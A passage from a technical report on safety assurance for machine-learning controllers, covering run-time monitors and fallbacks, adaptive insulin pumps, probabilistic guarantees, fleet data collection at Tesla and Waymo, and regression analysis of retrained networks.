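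Rushby compares the monitor to a guardrail. The untrusted controller runs until the system hits the guardrail, and then the certified controller takes over. Rushby suggests monitoring a Lyapunov function. In the worked example, the monitor could calculate *V* with *k*\* set to 11 and treat a lasting rise in *V* as a sign that *a* had gone above 11, outside the range the designers assumed.

A monitor can mislead even when it tracks a well-chosen quantity. If the controller had no dead zone and noise were pushing its gain up from 2, *V* would fall until the gain reached 11, and the monitor would report an improvement the whole time, which could be a minute and a half. According to Nguyen, the main difficulty with on-line monitoring tools is choosing what to monitor and what to infer from it. For this controller, a separate limit on *k* is the better check for drift.

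Rushby finds Simplex attractive for improving an aircraft's trim and reducing the number of gain schedules. The certified controllers would only have to be safe, not perform well, so they should cost less to develop and certify than conventional ones. Rushby is much more doubtful about using Simplex for damaged aircraft, where learning controllers promise the most benefit. The safeguard would have to be turned off at the moment of damage, because the certified controller suits only an intact aircraft. Rushby thinks an automatic switch for this would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one.

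### The aviation standard for run-time monitors

The standards organisation ASTM International published ASTM F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance when a function is too complex to certify by the usual methods, or when the developer cannot produce the evidence that DO-178C requires. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but says it may apply to some aspects of crewed ones.

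Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe its parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects the output, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. These parts must have the same assurance level as the function they protect, so if that function would need level A, the developer has to do level A work on all of them. The learned part can then have weaker evidence.

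One example written for the standard is a machine learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. ASTM allows a person to serve as a recovery function, but this helps only if the person has time to react.

At every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe must be available. Where either is missing, the developer has to build it or prohibit operation there.

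The worked example shows how quickly these conditions become restrictive. Suppose the actuator can deliver a correction of at most 20 and *a* is 10, the top of the assumed range. At *x* = 2, the error grows by 20 a second on its own, so the full correction can only hold it there, and no controller can recover from a larger error. Learning would not be fast enough to keep the error from passing 2. Starting from a gain of 2, with the dead zone in place, the error would peak at about 2.6 even if the actuator had no limit.

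The monitor therefore has to act before *x* reaches 2. At a gain of 2, the error grows 2.2-fold in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that takes that long to detect the problem and switch has to trip at 0.9. If the monitor takes half a second, the error grows 55-fold and the threshold drops to about 0.04. That threshold is well below the typical noise of 0.1, so the monitor would trip almost constantly.

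The handover can also change the correction abruptly. At an error of 0.9, switching from a gain of 2 to the fallback gain of 20 raises the correction from 1.8 to 18. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a fader that blends the two controllers, but blending takes time, so the designer has to lower the threshold further. Returning control to the learned controller too readily can make the system switch back and forth, which Nagarajan and colleagues list as a design concern. They also call for research on how to arbitrate between several monitors and recovery functions.

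Some products may have no safe fallback. Another example in the standard is a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a virtual boundary, so that it cannot reach a populated area, but an airliner cannot use this method.

Some safeguards work only for frozen models. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed the tables of two research collision-avoidance systems into neural networks. They ran each network on every point of a grid of possible inputs and stored the correct answers for the points it got wrong. Their best networks gave correct answers for at least 97% of the data, and the stored answers covered the rest, so the combined system was correct at every grid point. If such a network updated its weights in flight, it could make new errors that the stored answers don't cover. A learning controller therefore needs a monitor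 that checks its behaviour as it runs, whatever its weights are.

### Insulin controllers that adapt to the wearer

Some medical products learn in service with a regulator's permission. In May 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared Beta Bionics' iLet Dosing Decision Software, which controls an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. The software needs only the wearer's body weight to start. Every five minutes it calculates a dose from a glucose sensor's reading, and its algorithms continually adapt to the wearer's needs, which the clearance summary calls "lifelong adaptive learning". Separate algorithms handle background insulin, corrections and meals. The wearer announces meals as the usual amount, more than usual or less than usual.

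Fixed limits apply to insulin delivery, whatever the software has learned. Background insulin is limited to 11.5 units an hour, an automatic correction based on the sensor to 3 units, and a dose for an announced meal to 24 units. If the sensor stops sending data, the software temporarily gives background insulin based on past requirements and accepts fingerstick readings. This fallback is weaker than the one in a Simplex design because it relies on the wearer's history with the device, so if the software had adapted badly, the fallback might repeat the error.

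The makers tested the iLet in a randomised trial with 440 adults and children at 16 US sites. For 13 weeks, some participants used the iLet and the others continued their usual care. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, and a key secondary measure was time spent at dangerously low glucose. Participants could also join a 48- to 60-hour test of the fallback.

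Each participant's device learned different values, so a trial like this samples many learned states under real conditions, which the aviation methods struggle to do. But 440 people, including the comparison group, over 13 weeks add up to less than a million hours, and the most severe aircraft failures have to be rarer than one in a billion hours. The trial is also much shorter than the lifelong adaptation the software is meant to provide.

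The FDA requires more than a trial for this class of device. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the maker to trace every hazard to a control and validate each control in the final design. The device must keep treatment safe when communication fails, and must store a record of its commands, malfunctions and alarms. The agency can also require the maker to collect data after the product goes on sale. None of these conditions mentions learning, and the minimum record does not include learned values. A maker would do well to log those values anyway, because without them an investigator might know every dose a device gave but be unable to reconstruct why.

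Clearance text reproduced by Innolitics describes another controller in the class, whose continually adapting algorithm cannot start automated dosing until it has five consecutive hours of delivery history and at least two days of daily insulin totals. This precaution serves the same purpose as the rule that learned control should act only when appropriate.

The Omnipod 5 controller has a more independent fallback. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, after 20 minutes without sensor data it enters a limited mode that delivers no more than the pre-programmed background dose. The summary does not describe how the controller adapts, if it does, so it is better evidence about what the FDA accepts than about learning. In a 13-week trial with 240 people and no separate comparison group, average time in the target glucose range rose from 52.5% to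 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low blood sugar, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device. One had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, which they judged possibly related.

The maker warned against using the system in pregnancy, during critical illness or dialysis, or in anyone who needs less than 6 units of insulin a day, because nobody had evaluated its safety in these groups. A wearer can also turn the algorithm off and use the pump manually, as in the version that the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025. Developers in other industries could similarly limit use to the population they have tested.

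### Guarantees that hold only with a probability

Recent research combines neural networks that learn in operation with mathematical safety guarantees, which a developer may be tempted to use in the safety case. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that keeps a small drone away from obstacles in wind it has no model of. The controller is built around a control barrier function, a formula that is positive when the drone is at a safe distance and negative when it is too close. A hundred times a second, the controller picks the command closest to the desired one among those that will keep the formula from going negative.

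To do this it has to predict the effect of the wind, so a network learns that effect during the flight. The controller also needs an estimate of how wrong the network might be. It gets this through conformal prediction, which collects the network's recent prediction errors, gives the newest the most weight, and finds a margin that contains a chosen share of them. The controller then plans for the worst wind effect inside the margin. The chosen share determines the strength of the guarantee. Pan and colleagues used 60% in simulation, because a wider margin made the controller too cautious at the start, and 90% in flight tests with a 38-gram drone.

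In the simulations, the new controller never came too close to an obstacle, even when the disturbance changed over time. Under the same changing disturbance, a carefully tuned older adaptive method spent 42.5% of its time too close to a single obstacle. The older method's guarantee depended on a correct description of the form of the disturbance, which its designers did not have. The new method is an improvement, but its guarantee needs careful reading.

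The 90% is the probability that the true wind effect lies inside the margin. That might be tolerable at 100 decisions an hour, but at 100 a second, the true effect would fall outside the margin 36,000 times an hour. Most of these misses do no harm, since a miss is harmful only if the wind also pushes the drone the wrong way near an obstacle. But aviation's limits are rates per hour, and nobody can convert the 90% into an hourly accident rate without knowing how often misses are harmful.

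The guarantee also takes time to become valid. In simulation, the margin covered the true effect less often than intended until the controller had about ten seconds of data. Pan and colleagues therefore make the drone collect enough data before it trains its first network. A sudden change in the wind could later make the recent errors a poor guide again.

Pan and colleagues also did not use the theorem's margins in their flight tests. The theorem assumes limits on how abruptly the wind effect and the drone's path can change, and its margins are wide. In simulation, the drone that learned in operation kept an average distance of 1.1 to 2.6 metres from a single obstacle with these margins, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 metres with a simpler estimate. The flight tests used the simpler estimate, which is valid only if the estimate itself is good.

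A developer could still use such a controller as the high-performance part of a Simplex design, with a separately verified monitor and fallback around it. The safety case should then depend on the monitor and fallback, and treat the 90% as evidence of how rarely they will have to act. By comparison, the cap of 20 in the worked example holds at every update, including the first.

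## Freezing the model and collecting data from the fleet

A maker that cannot build a safety case for adaptation can still improve its product by retraining the model at the company instead of letting it learn in the product. The maker freezes a model, deploys it, detects useful cases in the field, uploads and labels them, retrains the model, tests the result and releases it as a new version. Developers of self-driving cars call this loop a data engine or data flywheel. Each version has its own baseline, so the product remains what the FAA calls "learned" AI.

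Fleet data consists of the recordings and measurements that deployed products send back. A fleet produces far more data than anyone can store or look at, and most of it shows ordinary driving that the model already handles well. Much of the work is choosing the small part worth keeping.

### The frozen version and its recorder

Engineers freeze a version by storing the weights under a version number, along with the code and training data that produced them, and disabling whatever updates the weights. The product also needs a recorder, a program that selects which data to save. The recorder can change much more often than the model. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes sending new recording rules to cars over the air without updating the driving software. With a new rule for cobblestone roads, cars could start collecting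 images within minutes.

An assessor should still examine the recorder, because in this design it reads numbers from inside the driving network. According to the patent, the recorder has "little to no impact" on driving, but the maker has to demonstrate that, for example by showing that the recorder cannot alter the network's memory or take processor time the network needs.

Each recording should include the version number of the model that was running, since a fleet usually runs more than one. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company had begun delivering a reduced version of its driving software to cars with an older computer. A mistake recorded in one of those cars may not occur in the full version.

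### Triggers

A trigger is a condition that makes the recorder save what the product has just sensed. A driver usually takes over after the mistake has begun, so the recorder must keep the last several seconds in memory at all times.

| Trigger | In its favour | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | A person judged that something was wrong | Mistakes the driver did not notice |
| Hard braking, sharp turn or close encounter | Simple to detect; finds near misses | Mistakes that happened to need no sudden manoeuvre |
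| Two models or sensors disagree | Works without a person | Mistakes that both make |
| Low confidence | Finds inputs that are hard for the model | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Classifier for a chosen object | Finds what the engineers ask for | Anything they have not thought of |
| Report from a rider or bystander | Independent of the model | Most events, because few people report them |

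A network that classifies objects gives each possible answer a score, and engineers usually treat the highest score as the network's confidence. If "bicycle" gets 0.55 and "motorcycle" 0.40, a trigger that saves images when confidence is below 0.6 would save this one. The score can be read as the probability of being right only if someone has checked it against real results.

Karpathy's patent describes how to build a classifier for a chosen object, such as a bicycle on the back of a car. Engineers collect perhaps a few hundred examples, run them through the existing driving network, and train a small classifier on the numbers from one of its inner layers, often the second to last. In the car, the classifier needs little computing power because it reuses numbers the driving network has already computed. If its score passes a threshold, the recorder saves the image with details such as the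 time, place and speed. A limit of one recording every 30 minutes prevents a car that stays behind the same bicycle rack from adding too many images to the dataset. Retraining the driving network changes the numbers in its inner layers, so engineers will probably have to retrain the classifiers as well.

TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla's engineers spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Some fired when camera readings conflicted with each other or with the radar, and others detected tunnel entrances or cars with objects on top.

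Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) object in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that most triggers evaluate each recording in isolation. A fixed rule will save the thousandth similar clip even though that clip adds almost nothing to the dataset. They propose a recorder that keeps a running summary of the dataset and values each new recording by how much closer it would bring the dataset to a target. If the target is equal numbers of day and night scenes and the dataset is 90% day, a night scene gets a high value. They have not yet validated the full design on the road. Such a recorder would itself learn in service, so a maker would have to separate it from the driving function well enough to reach level D in TR 5469.

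### Shadow mode and random samples

In shadow mode, a candidate model runs in deployed products on real inputs, but its output is only logged. TechTalks reports that Tesla compared its candidate's output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. This tests the candidate on real roads before it can hurt anyone, and each disagreement identifies a case worth uploading. The candidate's weights are frozen, like the deployed model's, so the car is not learning.

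Shadow mode is better for testing a model's perception than its driving. If the candidate model would have braked half a second earlier than the model in control, the log does not show what would have happened next, because the car did not brake then. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulators that replay recorded drives, where the surrounding traffic does not react to the tested car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulators in which other road users do react.

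The fleet should collect a random sample of clips alongside the triggered ones, even though random sampling is useless for collecting rare events. At 40 km/h, a 10-second clip covers about 0.11 km, so only one random clip in nine million would contain an event that happens once per million kilometres. But an error that occurs once per 1,000 km would appear about ten times in 90,000 clips, including cases where the model was confident. The random sample also shows how common each situation is. A model trained only on triggered clips might predict that every parked car is about to pull out.

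Engineers need a second source to find out what share of rare events a trigger catches. If riders report 100 events and the trigger had already saved 50 of them, it catches about half. This estimate assumes that the trigger catches events independently of whether riders report them. If both mostly catch dramatic events, the true share is lower.

### Uploads and labels

Privacy rules limit what a maker can upload. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* requires the owner's consent for camera recordings used in fleet learning, and says they will stay unlinked to the owner or car except after a safety event such as a collision. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that clips may be several megabytes, are collected only in limited scenarios, and may not capture an entire event. An engineer may therefore have a clip of a near miss that doesn't show its cause, and no way to get more data from the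 same car.

Tesla also promises to keep data only as long as its purpose requires. A maker working to IEC 61508 must be able to rebuild earlier baselines, so it needs to establish from the start that it may keep the training and test recordings for as long as the product is in use.

Once the clips arrive, people or software must label them with the right answers. People can interpret unfamiliar scenes but are slow. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the dataset for a 2021 Tesla release contained six billion labelled objects in a million 10-second videos. Labelling it by hand at one second per object would take more than 900 working years. Tesla combined human annotators with the old radar sensors and very large neural networks that would have been too slow to run in a car. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, has also described using automatic labelling alongside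 more than 2,500 annotators, for a store of over 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes).

An automatic labeller can use the whole clip, including events the car had not yet seen when it acted. But if engineers trained it on the same data as the driving model, it may make the same mistakes, and retraining on its labels would then reinforce them. People should therefore check a random sample of its labels as well as the ones that look doubtful. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists quality assurance for labels as a separate stage of the data engine.

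### Keeping test data apart

In Tesla's loop, as Dynamically Typed describes it, engineers turn wrong predictions into tests and add *similar* examples to the training data. If they used the same clips for both, the new model could pass the tests by memorising the clips.

Assigning whole drives to either training or testing is safer than splitting the data image by image, and dividing by vehicle or place is safer still. According to NVIDIA, Tesla's clips ran at 36 frames a second, so each 10-second clip contains 360 nearly identical images. If some are used for training and the rest for testing, the model is tested on images almost the same as those it trained on. Anonymous clips are difficult to divide by vehicle, which is a less obvious drawback of the privacy rules.

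NVIDIA also describes running the network through the scenarios "over and over until it operates without a mistake". A perfect score reached this way shows that engineers have fixed those scenarios, but it is weak evidence of the error rate on the road. To estimate that rate, they need a separate random test set that they use sparingly, because each round of adjustments based on its results makes it a little more like training data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, published in October 2026, considers weak reproducibility a drawback of Tesla's fleet-based testing. It also recommends stricter control of data versions, which at least lets engineers repeat a test on the same recordings.

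A retrained model that passes these tests must still be compared with the old one and released in stages. Tesla first puts it back into shadow mode, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025).

### How Tesla and Waymo run the loop

Tesla collects data from cars that belong to its customers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that Tesla had delivered 10.2 million cars by the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 1.74 million had an active subscription to Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes but still needs an attentive driver in customers' cars. The subscription figure includes owners who paid once, some of them years ago, so it measures access to the software better than use.

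The distance driven is more informative. Particle.news' *Tesla’s FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk’s Data Target* puts it at about 29 million miles a day. Tesla can also learn from cars that people drive themselves. Its head of AI, quoted by Teslarati, said the whole fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that software picks out the most valuable samples. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly half an hour per car.

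Tesla releases new versions of FSD every few weeks. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) dates the launch of FSD 14.3 to early April. Teslascope's *Software Updates*, a record kept from owners' cars, shows that versions 14.3.2 and 14.3.3 followed by about the end of May. It also lists five general software updates between 16 April and 29 May, 5 to 18 days apart, but a general update may not contain a new driving model.

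Waymo operates its own cars, so it depends much less on owners' consent. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo describes its stored data in exabytes (thousands of petabytes).

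With nobody in the driver's seat, there are no takeovers to trigger data collection, so Waymo uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving in the logs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers then generate a better way of driving through each flagged event and use it as training data, since the right answer for a driving decision is a better path rather than the name of an object. They test the retrained driver in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes. Waymo deploys the new version only after its safety framework has confirmed that there is no unreasonable risk. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives a release interval.

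Tesla plans to start the loop with its Optimus humanoid robots before it has a fleet of them. Tesla said in its second-quarter filing that the first robots will work in an "Optimus Academy", where they will collect training data. This avoids the problem of customers' consent, but a training site can supply only the situations that its staff think to set up or that happen to arise there.

### How long a rare event takes to collect

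Suppose engineers want 1,000 recordings of an event that occurs once per million kilometres, such as a mattress falling off the vehicle in front, and their triggers catch half of the cases. The time needed is

days = recordings wanted ÷ (vehicles × km per vehicle per day × events per km × share caught)

Ten thousand vehicles that each drive 50 km a day cover 500,000 km a day in total. They meet the event once every two days and record it once every four days, so collecting 1,000 recordings takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The table applies the same event and catch rate to the distances reported for Waymo and Tesla.

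| Fleet | Distance per day | Events met per day | Events recorded per day | Days to collect 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vehicles | 0.5 million km | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 1 million vehicles | 50 million km | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Waymo's fleet | about 0.88 million km | 0.9 | 0.44 | about 2,300 |
| Tesla cars using FSD | about 47 million km | 47 | 23 | about 43 |

Better triggers can't make up for a small fleet. Even if Waymo caught every case, it would need more than three years. Tesla's figure of 43 days is correct only if every owner agrees to share recordings. If only 40% did, it would need about 107 days.

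Reviewing false alarms is a bigger burden than storing them. If the trigger also fires wrongly once per 1,000 km, the million vehicles send 50,000 useless clips a day, or two million over the 40 days. At 5 megabytes each, these take up only 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. But a person who needs 30 seconds to reject each clip would take about nine working years to get through them. A stricter threshold might catch only a quarter of the events and fire wrongly once per 20,000 km. Collection would then take 80 days, but reviewers would have a tenth as many false alarms to reject.

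Most makers of industrial equipment are closer to the top row of the table. At the same catch rate, a fleet of 500 factory robots that work 16 hours a day and each meet some event once per 10,000 operating hours would need 2,500 days to collect 1,000 recordings. Such a maker will probably have to stage the event or simulate it. Reis and colleagues consider simulation cheap and repeatable, but they rate it below real recordings for accuracy and coverage of rare events.

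### Errors the loop misses

The most serious gap is in catching errors the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a network classifies the side of a white lorry as open sky with a confidence of 0.98, so the low-confidence trigger does not fire. A candidate in shadow mode that was trained on the same data may well make the same error, and a driver who has come to trust the system may not be looking. The main protections are random samples, reports from people and sensors of a different type. A maker that drops a sensor from its product to save money might therefore keep it on some cars as a check.

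Waymo writes that without a good Critic its driving model would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic is a separate model, but Waymo builds the Critic, the driving model and the simulator from the same foundation model, so all three could inherit the same error. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, and expert judgement before release, both of which are more independent.

The deployed model also shapes the data it collects. If it slows early near schools, the fleet will record few close encounters with children there, and engineers may wrongly conclude that such encounters are rare. If drivers switch it off in heavy rain, the fleet will record little about how the model drives in those conditions. When a driver takes over, the recording shows the driver's response, not what the model would have done next. Waymo once relied heavily on data from human drivers, but it now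 has far more driverless mileage than human-driven mileage. It argues that only driverless trips show how other people react to a driverless car. That is a good reason to collect such data, but relying on it means that the model's own behavior determines most of the next version's training data.

Owners who consent to sharing may differ from those who refuse, for instance in where they live or how they drive. A large dataset also isn't evidence that the next version is safe. Electrek notes that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, and calculates that this is about four times the rate of human drivers in similar conditions. Most of FSD's billions of miles were driven with a person ready to correct it.

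### Repeating a known error

Until the next release, every vehicle with the same frozen model can make the same mistake, even after engineers have understood it. In the worked example, a fleet of any size has to meet the event 2,000 times to record it 1,000 times. A larger fleet reaches that number sooner, but its size doesn't speed up labelling, retraining and testing. If those take 30 days, the fleet of 10,000 vehicles meets the event another 15 times in that period, and the fleet of a million meets it another 1,500 times.

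Regulators may treat such an error as a defect of the whole fleet. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about FSD, the request covered all versions of the software and all equipped cars made for the US market. According to Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost*, the request concerned traffic-signal violations and covered around 3 million cars.

In the meantime, a maker can reduce the harm by beginning retraining with fewer than 1,000 examples, or by relying on a run-time monitor, such as the separate layer in Waymo's cars that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It can also disable the function in the conditions where the error occurs. Disabling the function is quicker than retraining, but it also changes the approved system, so someone has to analyse the effects, such as a car handing control back to its driver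 in the middle of a junction.

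## Analysing the impact of a retrained network

After retraining a model on fleet data, engineers have to work out what the new version might have broken before they decide what to retest. Change impact analysis works well for ordinary code, where a small edit usually leads to a short list of tests. For a retrained network, it leads to a list of every test, so engineers have to start by comparing the outputs of the old and new versions instead.

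### Tracing a change through ordinary code

Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India who work on an industrial control system with over a million lines of code and SIL 2 certification. Before committing a change, developers fill in a form that lists the modified files with their SILs, the documents to update, the tests to run, and the requirements that the test department must recheck.

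Suppose a developer changes ten lines of code that filter the signal from the blade guard's cover sensor. Links recorded during development connect those lines to the requirement that the motor lose power once the cover rises 5 mm, and connect that requirement to the tests that lift the cover. Tests of the machine's language menu remain valid because the menu code never uses the signal. The developer might rerun a dozen tests out of a thousand.

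The engineers spent 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analyses, and one senior engineer estimated that a normal case took about four hours. Borg and colleagues heard more complaints about identifying the affected requirements, and the tests that a change touches only indirectly, than about finding the affected code. One engineer said he had no way to check whether his answers were right.

### Why the trace returns everything for a network

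Retraining normally changes every weight, and almost every output depends on almost every weight. A developer who filled in the same form for a retrained network would list one modified file, every requirement the network helps to meet, and every test of those requirements. The list would be correct, but it would not show where the risk lies.

Impact analysis hardly matters for recorded tests. A computer that takes 50 milliseconds per image can process 20,000 recorded images in about 17 minutes, so engineers should rerun them all. The difficulty is with work that needs people or vehicles, such as test-track runs and reviewing the hazard analysis, because nobody can repeat all of it every few weeks.

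The distance a network's weights have moved is not a reliable measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Shuffling the order of 1,000 neurons in a layer, and moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, changes nearly every number in that part of the file, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A small change in the weights can also alter the behaviour substantially. Suppose a car brakes when its network's score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.500, and pedestrians in dim light score 0.502. If the score is proportional to the last layer's weights, lowering those weights by 0.5% reduces it to 0.4995, and the car stops braking for pedestrians in dim light.

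Changes in a network's outputs are a better guide to the impact of retraining. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained 256 updated versions of language models and counted how many decisions changed outside the area each update was meant for. The count closely tracked how far the answer probabilities had moved on the same inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When training penalised the size of the weight change, at least 6.5% of the decisions that should have stayed the same still changed.

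Usama and Qadir also prove a simple bound. If an update changes each option's score by at most *δ*, a decision can change only where the old model's top option scored at most 2*δ* above the runner-up. Engineers can therefore check these close decisions first, but the bound doesn't help if some scores have changed a lot.

### Recording what changed

The analysis should begin with a record of everything that differs between the two training runs. Engineers will need this record to explain any regressions they find.

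| Item | What to record | A regression it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clips added and removed, by place, date and condition | Fewer night scenes, so more misses at night |
| Labels | Changes in the labelling rules, the people or the labelling software | Children on scooters now count as cyclists |
| Code | Versions of the training program, libraries and image processing | A new resizing routine blurs small figures |
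| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed | Flips scattered with no pattern |

A quirk in the training labels can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In one update, Usama and Qadir trained a model to classify science news as business. Business was always option C in the training examples, so the model partly learned to prefer the letter C, and over 80% of the unintended changes on unrelated questions were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced unintended changes in one model from 21.8% to 7.9% of decisions.

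Some changes after retraining come from the network's random starting weights, not from the new data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. A sensible control is therefore to retrain on the old data with a new random seed and count the changes. If that run produces almost as many regressions as the real update, the new data is probably not the cause.

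Even running the same model twice can give different answers. Usama and Qadir found that processing requests in different batches changed 0.7% to 0.95% of the model's decisions because of rounding. On 20,000 cases, that would be at least 140 changes. A vehicle computer that always performs its calculations in the same order may have none, but engineers should run the old version twice and compare the results to check.

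### Comparing outputs case by case

Suppose a network detects pedestrians for a car's automatic braking, and engineers run the old and new versions on 20,000 test cases that they kept out of training. The new version fixes 250 of the old version's 400 errors but introduces 150 new ones. The total number of errors falls to 300, which shows the net improvement but not the new errors.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
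|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 19,450 | 150 | 19,600 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 19,700 | 300 | 20,000 |

The 150 cases in the top row, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, are what Yan and colleagues call negative flips. They measure negative flips as a share of all cases, which is 0.75% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides negative flips by the new model's total errors, which gives 50%, meaning that the old model got half of those cases right.

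McNemar's test shows whether the net gain could be luck. It uses only the cases where exactly one version is right:

(250 − 150)² ÷ (250 + 150) = 25

If the two versions were equally good, fixes and flips would be equally likely, and the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A result of 25 would occur less than once in a million comparisons, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so twenty near-identical frames of one pedestrian should count as one case.

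A single run of each version is not enough to compare models whose output is partly random. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two language models, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and its physics performance fell overall. Comparing one run of each version missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were noise.

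Fleet data is usually unlabelled, so large comparisons between the old and retrained versions of a network can require a lot of labelling. When both versions give the same answer, however, the correct label cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, therefore labels only a sample of the cases where the versions disagree. In replayed tests, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled regardless of agreement. More than half of the harmless updates needed no labels, because the versions disagreed too rarely for accuracy to have fallen by more than the allowed amount.

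That label-free check is too coarse for the braking network, whose two versions disagree in at least 2% of cases. The disagreement rate alone therefore cannot rule out that the error rate has doubled from the old version's 2%. The method also doesn't label cases where both versions make the same mistake, so it measures whether the update made things worse but gives little evidence of whether either version is good enough.

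### Breaking the result down by hazard

The 20,000 test cases include 400 of children at dusk. Errors on these 400 rise from 8 to 14, or from 2% to 3.5%. Because they make up only 2% of the test set, the overall result, a net reduction of 100 errors, hides the six extra errors.

To find such a group, engineers have to break the results down by the hazards and operating conditions in the safety analysis, such as the type of road user, lighting, weather and speed. They should choose the groups before they see the results, because an engineer who searches freely will always find some group that got worse. With 100 groups and a 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance.

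The rise from 8 to 14 errors might be due to chance. Suppose the new version fixed four of the eight old errors and introduced ten. McNemar's formula gives about 2.6, below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. An exact calculation is better with so few cases, and it gives an 18% chance of a split at least this uneven if the two versions are equally good.

Releasing the new version requires evidence that children at dusk are at no greater risk, and 400 cases are too few to provide it. If the true rates match the observed ones, the engineers would need about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the regression. Holding the release while they collect them is reasonable for a hazard this serious.

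### From regressions to a list of retests

An engineer spending five minutes on each negative flip can review all 150 in about 12 hours and match each one to the safety requirement it affects. Many will be harmless. Classifying a child as an adult may not matter if the car brakes equally for both, and a tracking program may fill in a detection that is missed for only one frame. But a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in a second, so missing a child for one second could easily break a requirement to stop in time.

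The engineer then checks the record of changes for a cause. If the new dusk clips came from labelling software that missed small figures, correcting the labels is better than adding more clips. The findings also determine which of the expensive tests to repeat.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| Flips break a safety requirement | Hold the release, correct the cause, then repeat the comparison and the track tests for that requirement |
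| A hazardous group looks worse but is small | Collect more cases before deciding |
| Flips are scattered and harmless | Record the reasons for accepting them; the recorded tests are probably enough |
| Image processing, running time or memory use changed | Repeat the tests of the whole system on its own computer |
| A hazardous group has no flips | Rerun its cases with small disturbances, such as noise or dimmer light |

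The last row is included because a case can stay correct but become fragile. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that lose robustness on individual samples as well as updates that lose accuracy. After an update, a smudge on the lens may be enough to make the network miss a child whom the old version detected comfortably.

Going back to the old version is also a change, and engineers should analyse it in the same way. In the worked example, it would remove the 150 new errors but restore 250 old ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of switching versions in both directions for language models that judge search results. Under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of previously correct judgements wrong, whereas moving back made 21.8% wrong.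 These rates also varied with the prompt, so a maker has to compare versions using the product's own prompts.

### Training that penalises negative flips

Makers can also try to prevent regressions during training. The usual starting point is distillation, which trains a new model partly to reproduce an old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation preserves the old model's mistakes as well. Yan and colleagues introduced focal distillation, which adds this penalty for each training example:

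penalty = (1 + 5*r*) × distance between the old and new outputs

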